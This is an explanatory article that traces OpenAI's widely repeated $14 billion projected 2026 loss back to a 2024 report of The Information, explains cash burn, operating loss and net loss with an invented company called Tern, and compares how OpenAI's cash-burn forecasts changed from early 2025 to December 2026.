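# OpenAI's projected $14 billion loss for 2026: the report, the later forecasts and the results

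## What does it mean for OpenAI to lose $14 billion?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The claim that it will lose $14 billion in 2026 comes from projections it prepared for investors in 2024. Weinberg (2024) described them for the technology news outlet The Information in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. Many outlets presented the figure as new in January 2026, including PC Gamer in *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. It was already out of date, since Fortune (2025) had covered newer OpenAI forecasts two months earlier. The losses of 2026 have been far larger. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter alone was about $13.5 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The Information's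 *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash over the whole year.

### What OpenAI sells and who owns it

Most people know OpenAI through ChatGPT, which the company launched as a "research preview", according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer, Friar (2026). Individuals can pay for a better version. The Go plan costs $8 a month, Plus costs $20 and Pro costs between $100 and $200, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* by 张 (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Plus has the most subscribers, and its price has not changed since February 2023. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of revenue in early 2026.

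Companies buy ChatGPT for their staff, and developers buy access to the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model and get answers back. This side of the business has grown quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that enterprises now account for most of the company's revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

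Advertising is OpenAI's newest sizable business. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. Friar defended the decision at Davos in January, saying that the company had to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to people who cannot pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). By August, ad sales were running at about $1 billion a year, compared with the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. OpenAI says it is also in commerce and computing infrastructure, according to The AI Report's *OpenAI Outlines Multi-Faceted Business Model Built on Intelligence Scaling*.

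OpenAI's ownership is unusual because a nonprofit controls the company with a minority of the shares. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*, by board chair Taylor (2025), announced a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company must pursue a stated mission and consider everyone its business affects as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%.

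Those percentages change as new investors come in. Microsoft put its own stake at about 25% in its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026. The Foundation's shares and its rights to more shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI Group has ordinary shares and keeps ordinary accounts, so "loss" and the terms below mean the same for it as for any other company.

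### How a private company's finances become public

Companies listed on an American stock exchange have to publish accounts every quarter. OpenAI is not listed, so it does not have to. In June 2026 it applied confidentially for a listing, according to 张, but a confidential application keeps the accounts private until the company decides to go ahead. Nearly everything published about its finances has therefore come out indirectly, through sources that vary in reliability.

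Published figures on OpenAI's finances usually come from its investor updates. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results. The Information and Bloomberg got the revenue figure from people familiar with the matter, and a Wall Street Journal reporter saw documents showing the losses (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Such figures are probably accurate but incomplete, because the company chooses which measures to show investors and reporters usually print only some of them.

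Leaks of full accounts are rarer and more useful. In June 2026 the technology writer Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited statements for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times independently verified. The figures cover the whole income statement and can be used to test older estimates. In 2024 The Information calculated from internal data and conversations with people involved in the business that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion that year. The audited net loss was $8.84 billion, of which the accounts assigned $3.74 billion to minority holders and $5.09 billion to the company itself. The estimate was therefore close to the loss assigned to the company but far below the total net loss.

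The third way to estimate OpenAI's losses is from its business partners' accounts, which are easy to misread. Microsoft does not book a fixed percentage of what OpenAI loses. It calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI paid out all its net assets at their book value, and records the change in that amount, because its rights in such a payout differ from its percentage of the shares. In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft disclosed that its share of OpenAI's losses had cost it $3.1 billion in the quarter to 30 September. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* divided that by Microsoft's 27% stake and suggested that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion. That calculation wrongly treats the $3.1 billion as a fixed percentage of OpenAI's loss, and it uses a stake that dates from the October restructuring, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft's figure can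 differ so much from its percentage of OpenAI's losses that over the full year to June 2026 it recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI, mostly because the restructuring and new funding had changed the value of its stake.

### The terms

Revenue is what customers pay or owe for a period's sales, before subtracting any costs. Companies can count even this differently. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so comparing their revenue makes Anthropic look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

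Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September 2026, or a little over $4 billion a month. Its revenue was $10 billion for the whole third quarter, and it expects about $35 billion for all of 2026. These figures can all be right because, when sales are growing fast, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve exceeds what the company has earned over the year.

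Most of an AI company's costs come from two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training produces a model, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference runs the finished model, so its cost rises with every question a user asks. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a chatbot is mostly inference. If the margin is 40%, 40 cents of each dollar of revenue remain to pay for everything else, including training.

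The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue. Those costs include stock compensation, which is pay that staff receive as shares rather than cash. Companies that pay a lot of it often prefer to quote an adjusted operating loss, which leaves it out. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $13.5 billion with stock compensation and $10.9 billion without it. Landymore calls the smaller figure simply "operating losses", so a reader who also saw the article with the larger figure might think one of them was wrong.

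The net loss is the operating loss adjusted for interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash burn, which analysts also call negative free cash flow, is a separate measure of how much more cash a company spends on operations and investment than they bring in.

### One year, four different losses

OpenAI's cash burn, operating loss and net loss can differ widely. PC Gamer noted that OpenAI's projections appeared alongside a cash burn of only $340 million in half a year, and that nobody had explained how this was consistent with losses in the billions. Large gaps remained in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI had a cash burn of about $3.7 billion, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a net loss of more than $21.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

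An invented company makes it easier to see how this happens. Call it Tern. It has one AI model and sells access to it.

In its third year, Tern has revenue of $100 million. Running the model for customers costs $60 million, so the gross margin is 40%. Training the next model costs $70 million, and salaries, rent and marketing cost another $40 million. Staff also receive shares worth $30 million. Costs total $200 million, so the operating loss is $100 million. Excluding the shares, the adjusted operating loss is $70 million.

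Tern spent no cash on the $30 million in shares, and its computing supplier has agreed to wait until next year for $40 million of the training bill. Customers have paid $20 million in advance for subscriptions that run into next year. Tern has that cash now but will count it as revenue later. It also paid $10 million in interest on a loan and bought $10 million of servers on the last day of December, too late for any of their price to count as a cost of this year. In all, Tern took in $120 million in cash and paid out $150 million.

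The net loss moves the other way. Interest adds $10 million to it. Tern's early investors also have the right to convert their money into shares at a price fixed long ago. Because Tern's value has risen sharply, that right is now worth $150 million, up from $60 million in January. Accountants treat this right as something Tern owes, so they record the $90 million increase as a loss, even though no money changed hands.

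| Measure | How it comes about | Tern's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn | $150 million out, $120 million in | $30 million |
| Adjusted operating loss | $170 million of costs (without shares), $100 million of revenue | $70 million |
| Operating loss | Add $30 million of stock compensation | $100 million |
| Net loss | Add $10 million of interest and $90 million of revaluation | $200 million |

A headline could truthfully give any of the four figures, and which one is useful depends on the question. Cash burn is most useful for judging whether Tern will run out of money, though this year's figure is low partly because of timing. Next year Tern has to pay its supplier the $40 million it owes and serve $20 million of subscriptions for which it has already received the cash. The operating loss is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs. Leaving out stock compensation makes sense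 when counting cash, but issuing the shares leaves each of Tern's existing owners with a smaller share of the company. The net loss is probably the least informative of the four in a year like this one, because nearly half of it reflects a change in Tern's share price.

### Spreading the training bill

One more choice can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a few years later Tern has revenue of $200 million. Inference costs $80 million, all other running costs, including shares, come to $60 million, and Tern spends $90 million in January on training a new model. If it charges the whole training bill to that year, its costs are $230 million and it reports an operating loss of $30 million.

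Tern might argue instead that the model will earn money for three years, so a third of the training cost should count in each year. Then the year's costs include only $30 million of training. Total costs fall to $170 million, and Tern reports an operating profit of $30 million. Its subscription sales, the bills it has paid and its bank balance are the same under either method.

The method is reasonable for things that last. Microsoft spreads the cost of software for its own use over three years, and the cost of servers and network equipment over two to six. But nobody knows how long an AI model will last. If a rival releases something better and Tern retires its model after twelve months, Tern has to record the remaining $60 million as an expense at once.

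Spreading the cost of training also postpones it without removing it. If Tern trains a $90 million model every year, then by the third year its accounts include a third of the bill for each of three models, which comes to $90 million again. Spreading continues to reduce the reported cost only while the bills keep growing. If the bills were $90 million, $180 million and $360 million in successive years, the third year's accounts would include $30 million, $60 million and $120 million, or $210 million in total, although Tern spent $360 million on training that year. Training bills normally grow fast at companies that build frontier models, so a reported profit from one of them means little unless the reader knows how it accounts for training.

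OpenAI appears to count the full cost of training its models as an expense in the year it incurs it. Its audited accounts for 2025 include $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft in that year's research and development expenses, and Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training. If so, OpenAI could have spent the same amount but reported a smaller operating loss by spreading the cost over several years.

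## What did The Information report, and when?

In early October 2024, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round that valued it at $157 billion. While raising the money, it had sent potential investors financial projections, parts of which leaked. The New York Times got some of the figures first, and *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) summarized them on 28 September. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to have revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. Outsiders still did not know how much it expected to lose in the years between 2024 and 2029.

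The Information published Weinberg's article on 9 October 2024. It emailed the article to readers that day, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecast Suggests Five Years Until Profit* gives the same date.

### The figures in the article

According to the passages Siegler quotes in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, OpenAI's losses could rise "as high as $14 billion in 2026", nearly three times the loss it expected for 2024. Losses from 2023 to 2028 would total $44 billion, and in 2029 the company would make $14 billion in profit on $100 billion in revenue.

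The losses and the profit leave out stock compensation, one of OpenAI's biggest expenses, so they are closest to an adjusted operating loss or profit. Even if everything had gone to plan, OpenAI's accounts for 2026 would have shown an operating loss of more than $14 billion.

OpenAI probably expected its annual losses to peak in 2026 and then shrink. If $5 billion of the $44 billion total fell in 2024 and $14 billion in 2026, only about $25 billion remained for 2023, 2025, 2027 and 2028 combined.

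Training was the main reason for the loss. OpenAI expected to spend close to $10 billion on it in 2026, or $9.5 billion according to Business Insider's *It will be a while before OpenAI turns a profit* (2024). Research would cost another $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. OpenAI planned to spend more than $200 billion over the rest of the decade, again excluding stock compensation, with 60% to 80% of each year's spending going to training or running models.

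TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*, a column from the same month, gives OpenAI's 2024 revenue as $4 billion. That year OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference, $700 million on salaries and $500 million on data, and to pay Microsoft $700 million as its share of revenue. Those costs total $6.9 billion. To lose $5 billion, OpenAI must have had about $2 billion of other costs that the column does not list.

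The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected its personnel costs to rise from $700 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. Spending on data would fall to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. Microsoft would keep taking a share of OpenAI's revenue, which Business Insider puts at 20%.

For the plan to work, revenue had to grow about 25-fold in five years. Most of the revenue would come from ChatGPT, whose sales Siegler says would grow from about $3 billion in 2024 to nearly $40 billion in 2028 and $55 billion in 2029. Nearly $25 billion more would come in 2029 from "other products", a line of business that did not yet exist. The possible products listed in the article included agents that operate a person's computer, a research assistant, the video generator Sora, a search product and software for robots. Sales to developers would bring in the remaining $20 billion or so.

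OpenAI also expected its gross margin to rise. It was 41%, and The Decoder reports a target of 67% by 2028, roughly the margin of cloud software startups. The price of ChatGPT might double by 2029.

### How OpenAI could lose $3 billion and burn $340 million

According to the same documents, OpenAI burned only about $340 million in cash in the first half of 2024 and had about $1 billion left before the new funding arrived. That rate of spending is hard to reconcile with an expected loss of $5 billion for the year.

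*OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026* (Li, 2024), published on 11 October 2024, gave the explanation that PC Gamer found missing in 2026. Li reports that OpenAI's net loss for the first half of 2024 was $3 billion, and that much of it came from stock compensation and from computing that OpenAI did not pay for in cash. Li gives the stock compensation as $15 billion and says it was about equal to revenue for the same period. The $15 billion is almost certainly a misprint for $1.5 billion, since OpenAI's revenue for all of 2024 was only about $4 billion.

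With that correction, the numbers are consistent. Subtracting $1.5 billion of stock compensation from the $3 billion loss leaves $1.5 billion, of which OpenAI paid $340 million in cash. The other $1.2 billion or so would be mostly computing. The Decoder notes that Microsoft appeared to be providing part of its investment as credits that covered some of OpenAI's cloud bills. OpenAI had to record that computing as an expense but didn't pay for it in cash.

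### Why the headline said "imply"

In Weinberg's headline, the projections "imply" a $14 billion loss. The article attributes the figure to "an analysis of data contained in OpenAI financial documents", and Business Insider says The Information did the analysis. So the data was OpenAI's, but The Information chose which costs to count and calculated the loss. The $44 billion total and the $14 billion profit came from the same analysis.

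OpenAI was showing investors a more flattering measure of profit. Siegler says in a footnote that OpenAI projected a profit in 2026, and that this "seems" to come from spreading the cost of training over several years. TheWrap, however, quotes The Information as writing that OpenAI was emphasizing "a metric of profitability that excludes some major expenses", including the billions it spent on training each year. These descriptions differ because spreading the cost would still leave part of it in each year's accounts.

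The quotation is better evidence than the footnote because it is The Information's own wording, while Siegler was only guessing at the method. Spreading the $10 billion of training costs over several years also could not by itself turn the 2026 loss into a profit, since removing the full $10 billion would still leave a loss of $4 billion.

If the measure also left out the $5 billion for research, the loss would become a profit of about $1 billion. That would fit the phrase "some major expenses", but this reconstruction uses rounded figures and assumes Siegler was right that the documents showed a profit in 2026. It seems fairly safe to say that OpenAI's preferred measure left out training and probably something else too.

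OpenAI told investors that it could raise or lower training costs in future, which was its argument for leaving them out. A company might reasonably want to show how its finances would look without spending that it can stop. TheWrap's column also points out that o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, did much of its work after the user asked a question, which moved some of the cost from training to inference.

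But the column calls the measure "fuzzy math", which seems fair. OpenAI planned to keep developing larger models. If it had stopped, rivals would presumably have overtaken it and customers would have had less reason to pay. The projected revenue depended on training those models, so a profit figure that includes the revenue but excludes the training costs does not reflect how OpenAI planned to operate. The Information's $14 billion estimate was therefore more realistic, even though it left out stock compensation.

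### How the figure came back in January 2026

The $14 billion figure began to circulate again fifteen months later. An early article, Windows Central's *OpenAI might torch $14 billion in 2026, hitting bankruptcy by next year*, attributes the loss to unspecified "reports" and cites an Instagram account called artificialintelligenceee as its source for them. It does not link the figure to The Information.

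Windows Central covered the original report in autumn 2024 in *OpenAI may endure massive $44 Billion losses before seeing profit in 2029*, which names The Information as its source. Kevin Okemwa wrote both that article and the 2026 one, which does not connect the two stories.

The surviving copy of the 2026 article is undated, but the article must have existed by 20 January, because a copy of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces $14 Billion Deficit as Infrastructure Bills Spark Severe Bankruptcy Risk* saved that day repeats whole sentences from it. On 21 January the gaming and entertainment site Dexerto published Busby's (2026) *OpenAI could face $14 billion in losses by 2026*. Busby credited Windows Central and warned that the projections were "not official guidance from OpenAI itself".

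A mistake about computing costs helps show who copied whom. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI took in up to $13 billion a year and spent up to $1.4 billion on computing. That would have left OpenAI more than $11 billion after computing costs, and a $14 billion loss would make little sense. The $1.4 billion figure probably came from the $1.4 *trillion* of compute commitments that Windows Central had described in another article.

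IBTimes UK and Windows Report's *OpenAI Could Face $14 Billion Loss in 2026 as AI Costs Surge* both repeated the $1.4 billion. The Windows Report article said the loss came from "new projections" and that the two figures showed a widening gap between income and expenses. They show the opposite, since the income is nine times the expense. Neither outlet seems to have compared the numbers before repeating them, so their articles add no evidence for a $14 billion loss.

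Windows Central also combined figures from different forecasts. Alongside the $14 billion, it mentioned a projected loss of $8 billion in 2025, rising to $40 billion by 2028. The $40 billion cannot come from the same forecast as the $14 billion, which had total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028. Losses of $14 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2028 would alone total $54 billion.

PC Gamer named The Information and gave many figures that are missing from Windows Central's 2026 article, including the $44 billion of total losses, the $200 billion of spending and the $340 million of cash burn. It must have used Weinberg's article or a detailed summary of it, but it called its source "a new report".

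The surviving copy of PC Gamer's article is also undated. The article was probably out by 22 January, when the technology site TechStory published *OpenAI Prepares for Years of Heavy Losses as It Bets Big* (Harikrishnan, 2026). This piece has the same figures, the same mistakes about years and the same comparison with the chip company Nvidia, whose revenue in 2025 was around $130 billion. Harikrishnan also complains that the report does not explain how the small cash burn fits with the large losses, a comment that PC Gamer made first.

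On 29 January, Buntz (2026) wrote in *Facing $14B losses in 2026, OpenAI is now seeking $100B in funding* that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and a cumulative $115 billion through 2029. The $14 billion was the old figure, but the $115 billion came from a later forecast and measured cash burn, as Fortune had reported in November 2025. In the 2024 forecast, losses of $44 billion followed by a profit of $14 billion would have left OpenAI about $30 billion down by the end of 2029.

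### The evidence that the source was old

Readers can date PC Gamer's article from its contents, because it moves 2024 figures forward by a year. The October 2024 coverage gives the original years.

| Figure | October 2024 coverage | PC Gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of about $4 billion | 2024 | 2025 |
| Cash burn of $340 million | First half of 2024 | First half of "the most recent financial year" |
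| Data costs of $500 million | 2024 | "This year" |
| Loss about a third as large as 2026's | 2024 | 2025 |

The revenue figure is the clearest sign. PC Gamer put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, less than a third of the roughly $13 billion shown in the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. Those accounts did not become public until June 2026, but PC Gamer had other reasons to be suspicious. Windows Central was already reporting revenue of up to $13 billion, and Buntz reports that OpenAI's finance chief had put annualized revenue above $20 billion by the end of 2025. A company does not usually reach that rate after a year with only $4 billion in revenue.

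The list of future products was also out of date. PC Gamer described research assistants as "mooted new services", but by then OpenAI already had one, called Deep Research. Buntz includes it among the products that the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to use.

Searches for the headline and the figures turn up no January 2026 article in The Information that repeats the numbers. They could have missed a brief item, because most of The Information's work is behind a paywall, but a new forecast is very unlikely. OpenAI would have had to give investors projections in 2026 that matched those of 2024 in every reported detail and put its 2025 revenue at less than a third of the real amount.

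Buntz cites a report by The Information that month that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were discussing an investment of up to $60 billion in OpenAI. The Information's next big story about the company's forecasts was Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. It appeared on the night of Friday 20 February, according to a column in The Information that Sunday. That is about a month too late to be PC Gamer's source, and the story's numbers are different. The January figures almost certainly came from Weinberg's article of 9 October 2024.

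### The forecast that was current in January 2026

When these articles came out, OpenAI's latest known forecast was that it would burn $17 billion in cash during 2026, as The Information had reported in 2025. The older $14 billion figure is a projected loss rather than cash burn, so the difference between the two does not mean that the outlook had worsened by $3 billion.

The difference between the $14 billion loss and cash burn comes from bills paid late and equipment bought early, as in the Tern example, and from computing that OpenAI pays for with credits. Stock compensation does not contribute, since the $14 billion leaves it out and cash burn never includes it.

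OpenAI's losses have tended to be much larger than its cash burn. In the first half of 2024, its net loss was almost nine times its cash burn, or more than four times excluding stock compensation. In the first quarter of 2026, its operating loss was two and a half times its cash burn. These ratios aren't a reliable rule, because they depend on when particular bills fall due, but they suggest that when OpenAI expected to burn $17 billion in cash, it also expected to lose considerably more than that.

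It would be fairer to compare cash with cash. The published accounts of the 2024 projections give no cash burn for 2026, but Siegler made a rough estimate at the time that OpenAI would need a little over $30 billion to operate from 2025 to 2028. As of January 2026, OpenAI's forecast was $115 billion of cash burn through 2029. The later figure covers an extra year, and Siegler's was an outsider's calculation, but neither difference is enough to explain a gap of more than $80 billion. In February, OpenAI again raised its forecast of cash burn for 2026 alone, from $17 billion to $25 billion, according to The Decoder.

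## How did OpenAI's forecasts change after 2024?

At the start of 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in cash during 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion in the autumn of 2025, to $25 billion in February 2026 and to $45 billion by December.

Unlike the $14 billion figure, nearly all the forecasts that have leaked since 2024 are for cash burn, not losses. The main exception is a projected operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, from documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The coverage therefore shows how much cash OpenAI expected to need, but little about the loss it expected for 2026.

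The Information first reported the yearly cash figures in the table, and The Decoder listed them in *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The totals for May and July 2026 come from the Financial Times. The other totals are sums of the rounded yearly figures. All amounts are in billions of dollars. A minus sign means burn or loss, and a dash means the coverage gives no figure.

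| Forecast | Measure | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 | First cash-positive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Cash burn | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 | 2029 |
| September 2025 | Cash burn | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 | 2030 |
| November 2025 | Operating loss | – | – | −74 | – | – | – | 2029 or 2030 |
| February 2026 | Cash burn | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 | 2030 |
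| May 2026 | Free cash flow | – | – | – | – | – | −305 | – |
| July 2026 | Free cash flow | – | – | – | – | – | −278 | – |
| December 2026 | Cash burn | −45 | −40 | – | – | – | – | – |

### Early 2025: a plan that paid for itself by 2030

In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $29.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI also expected to become cash-positive in 2029, when revenue would top $125 billion, according to Quartz (2025). In April The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $46 billion from 2025 to 2028 and to reach $174 billion in revenue in 2030, according to CTech's *OpenAI eyes $13B in revenue this year, $174B by 2030*.

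Accounts of the April article differ on OpenAI's projected cash surplus for 2029. The Decoder gives nearly $12 billion, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* gives about $2 billion. The larger figure is almost certainly right because it fits The Information's September report that OpenAI now expected to burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than before. Subtracting a $12 billion surplus from the earlier forecast's $46 billion of burn gives an old total of $34 billion, $81 billion below the new one. With a $2 billion surplus, the difference would be only $71 billion.

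Under its early 2025 plan, OpenAI would burn $39 billion from 2026 to 2028, then take in $53 billion more than it spent over 2029 and 2030. An investor who believed the plan could expect the company to need funding for a few more years and then recover the cash it had burned.

### Autumn 2025: one forecast in two measures

The September forecast raised expected cash burn the most for 2028. OpenAI had expected its burn to fall to $11 billion that year, but now expected it to peak at $47 billion. (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025) gives $45 billion.) The forecast for 2025 rose much less, by about $1.5 billion to more than $8 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025).

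OpenAI also raised its revenue forecast for 2030 from $174 billion to about $200 billion. But it cut expected API revenue by $5 billion over five years and expected revenue from agents by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* (2025). Higher forecasts for ChatGPT, including revenue from free users, more than made up for the cuts.

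Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported a projected operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028. The figure probably came from the same forecast as the September numbers, not from a new, worse one. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) notes that OpenAI had shown the documents to investors that summer. The documents put cash burn at 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The September forecast had burn of $17 billion on revenue of $30 billion in 2026, and $35 billion on $60 billion in 2027, which is 57% and 58%. The documents also put the 2028 loss at roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, which implies revenue of about $99 billion, compared with about $100 billion in the September forecast.

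OpenAI seems to have forecast a cash burn of $47 billion and an operating loss of $74 billion for the same year in the same plan. Stock compensation and bills due later could explain much of the difference. If the operating loss were also about 1.6 times the cash burn in 2026, a burn of $17 billion would mean an operating loss of around $27 billion. This is only a rough guess, but it is nearly twice the $14 billion that newspapers and websites were reporting in January 2026.

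Smith also gives a "net loss" of $9 billion for 2025. This is probably mislabeled cash burn, since it matches the September forecast of cash burn for that year.

The bank HSBC projected in November 2025 that OpenAI would face a $207 billion funding shortfall by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Cumulative burn should be larger than the shortfall, because a company can cover part of its burn with money it already has. HSBC therefore probably expected OpenAI to burn well over twice as much cash as OpenAI itself forecast.

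### February 2026: $111 billion more

OpenAI's own forecast soon moved closer to HSBC's. In February, The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27% and had more than doubled its forecast for cash burn through 2030, raising it by $111 billion.

The yearly figures add up to a net burn of $179 billion from 2026 to 2030, compared with $69 billion in the September forecast. The difference of $110 billion matches the reported $111 billion apart from rounding, so the reported figure therefore includes the surplus that OpenAI expected in 2030. In the four years before that, OpenAI would have burned $218 billion, and its investors or lenders would have had to supply most of it.

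OpenAI also expected the extra revenue to come much later than the extra burn. The September forecast was for about $535 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, so a 27% increase would add roughly $144 billion. But the 2026 forecast stayed at $30 billion, and the 2027 forecast rose only from $60 billion to about $62 billion, so nearly all the additional revenue must have been forecast for 2028 or later. OpenAI expected to burn $30 billion more in 2026 and 2027 alone.

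People often confuse cash burn with spending. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note for the financial data company PitchBook, gives cumulative cash burn of about $665 billion through 2030, but that was the amount OpenAI planned to spend on training and running its models, and revenue would pay for most of it. CTech makes the opposite mistake, calling the $46 billion of burn forecast in early 2025 "expenses". OpenAI's expenses over the four years of that forecast would have been several times as large.

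### Whether the May and July totals are comparable

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, compared with about $305 billion in a projection from May. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that newspapers were treating this $27 billion improvement as alarming news.

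The forecast improved compared with May's, but the February forecast for the same five years was much lower. All three totals in principle measure cash burn, but there are two reasons to be cautious about comparing them.

The published accounts of the May and July forecasts give no yearly figures, so their totals could either include a surplus in 2030 or count only the years in which OpenAI burns cash. February's forecast totals $179 billion with the 2030 surplus included and $218 billion without it. The July figure is $99 billion above the first total and $60 billion above the second. For May, the differences are $126 billion and $87 billion. OpenAI's cash outlook worsened considerably after February on either reading.

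A change in what OpenAI counted is harder to rule out. Partners pay for much of the construction of its data centers, and Stan notes that free cash flow does not capture the financial burden on those partners. If OpenAI arranged between May and July for partners to pay for more of the construction, its projected burn would fall even if it planned to use as much computing as before. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, suggests instead that sales were going better than expected. Both explanations could be true, and without the yearly figures there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

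The July presentation also went to a different audience. OpenAI had drawn up earlier forecasts for potential shareholders, whereas a partner in a computing deal mainly wants to know how much capacity OpenAI will need and whether it can pay. OpenAI may therefore have presented the numbers differently, though that is no reason to think they are wrong.

### December 2026: the same two-year burn, much more spending

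On 1 December, The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was roughly 80% above the company's forecast, which must mean the $25 billion forecast from February. OpenAI had made at least two other projections since then, so it may have known for months that $25 billion was too low.

OpenAI's forecast of its total cash burn for 2026 and 2027 hardly changed, from $82 billion in February to $85 billion in December. Dina reports that OpenAI now expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and about $105 billion in 2027. These revenue forecasts suggest that the company had not simply brought some of its 2027 spending forward.

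Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's planned spending. The estimate is rough because customers may pay before or after OpenAI counts their payments as revenue. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | February 2026 | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| 2026 cash burn | 25 | 45 | +20 |
| 2026 implied spending | 55 | 80 | +25 |
| 2027 revenue | 62 | 105 | +43 |
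| 2027 cash burn | 57 | 40 | −17 |
| 2027 implied spending | 119 | 145 | +26 |
| Two-year revenue | 92 | 140 | +48 |
| Two-year cash burn | 82 | 85 | +3 |
| Two-year implied spending | 174 | 225 | +51 |

Implied spending rose by about $25 billion for both 2026 and 2027. OpenAI may have moved some payments from 2027 into 2026, but if so, it replaced them with others. The projected cash burn rose for 2026 because most of that year's extra spending had no extra revenue to cover it. It fell for 2027 because OpenAI expects that year's extra revenue to exceed the extra spending by $17 billion.

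The December total is therefore much less reliable than the February one. The 2026 part is fairly safe, since only a month of the year remained, but the 2027 part depends on revenue tripling that year. In February, OpenAI had expected it to roughly double. Even in 2026, revenue will have grown only about 2.7 times, from $13.1 billion to $35 billion, and from a much smaller base.

If OpenAI's revenue in 2027 were $62 billion, as it expected in February, instead of $105 billion, it would have $43 billion less coming in but fewer customers to serve. The February forecast assumed future gross margins of between 52% and 67%. At 52%, OpenAI would save about $21 billion in direct costs, so its burn would rise by $22 billion, to $62 billion. If it had already committed to paying for the computing and could not cut the bill, the burn could reach $83 billion. The two-year total would therefore be between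 $107 billion and $128 billion.

OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 probably predates December. The July presentation projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and 鲍 gives a total of about $840 billion for the five years. That leaves about $454 billion for 2027 through 2029. If revenue grew at a constant rate from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would total only about $374 billion in those three years, including $64 billion in 2027. To reach $454 billion, OpenAI must have expected unusually fast growth early on. Revenue of about $105 billion in 2027 would be consistent with that.

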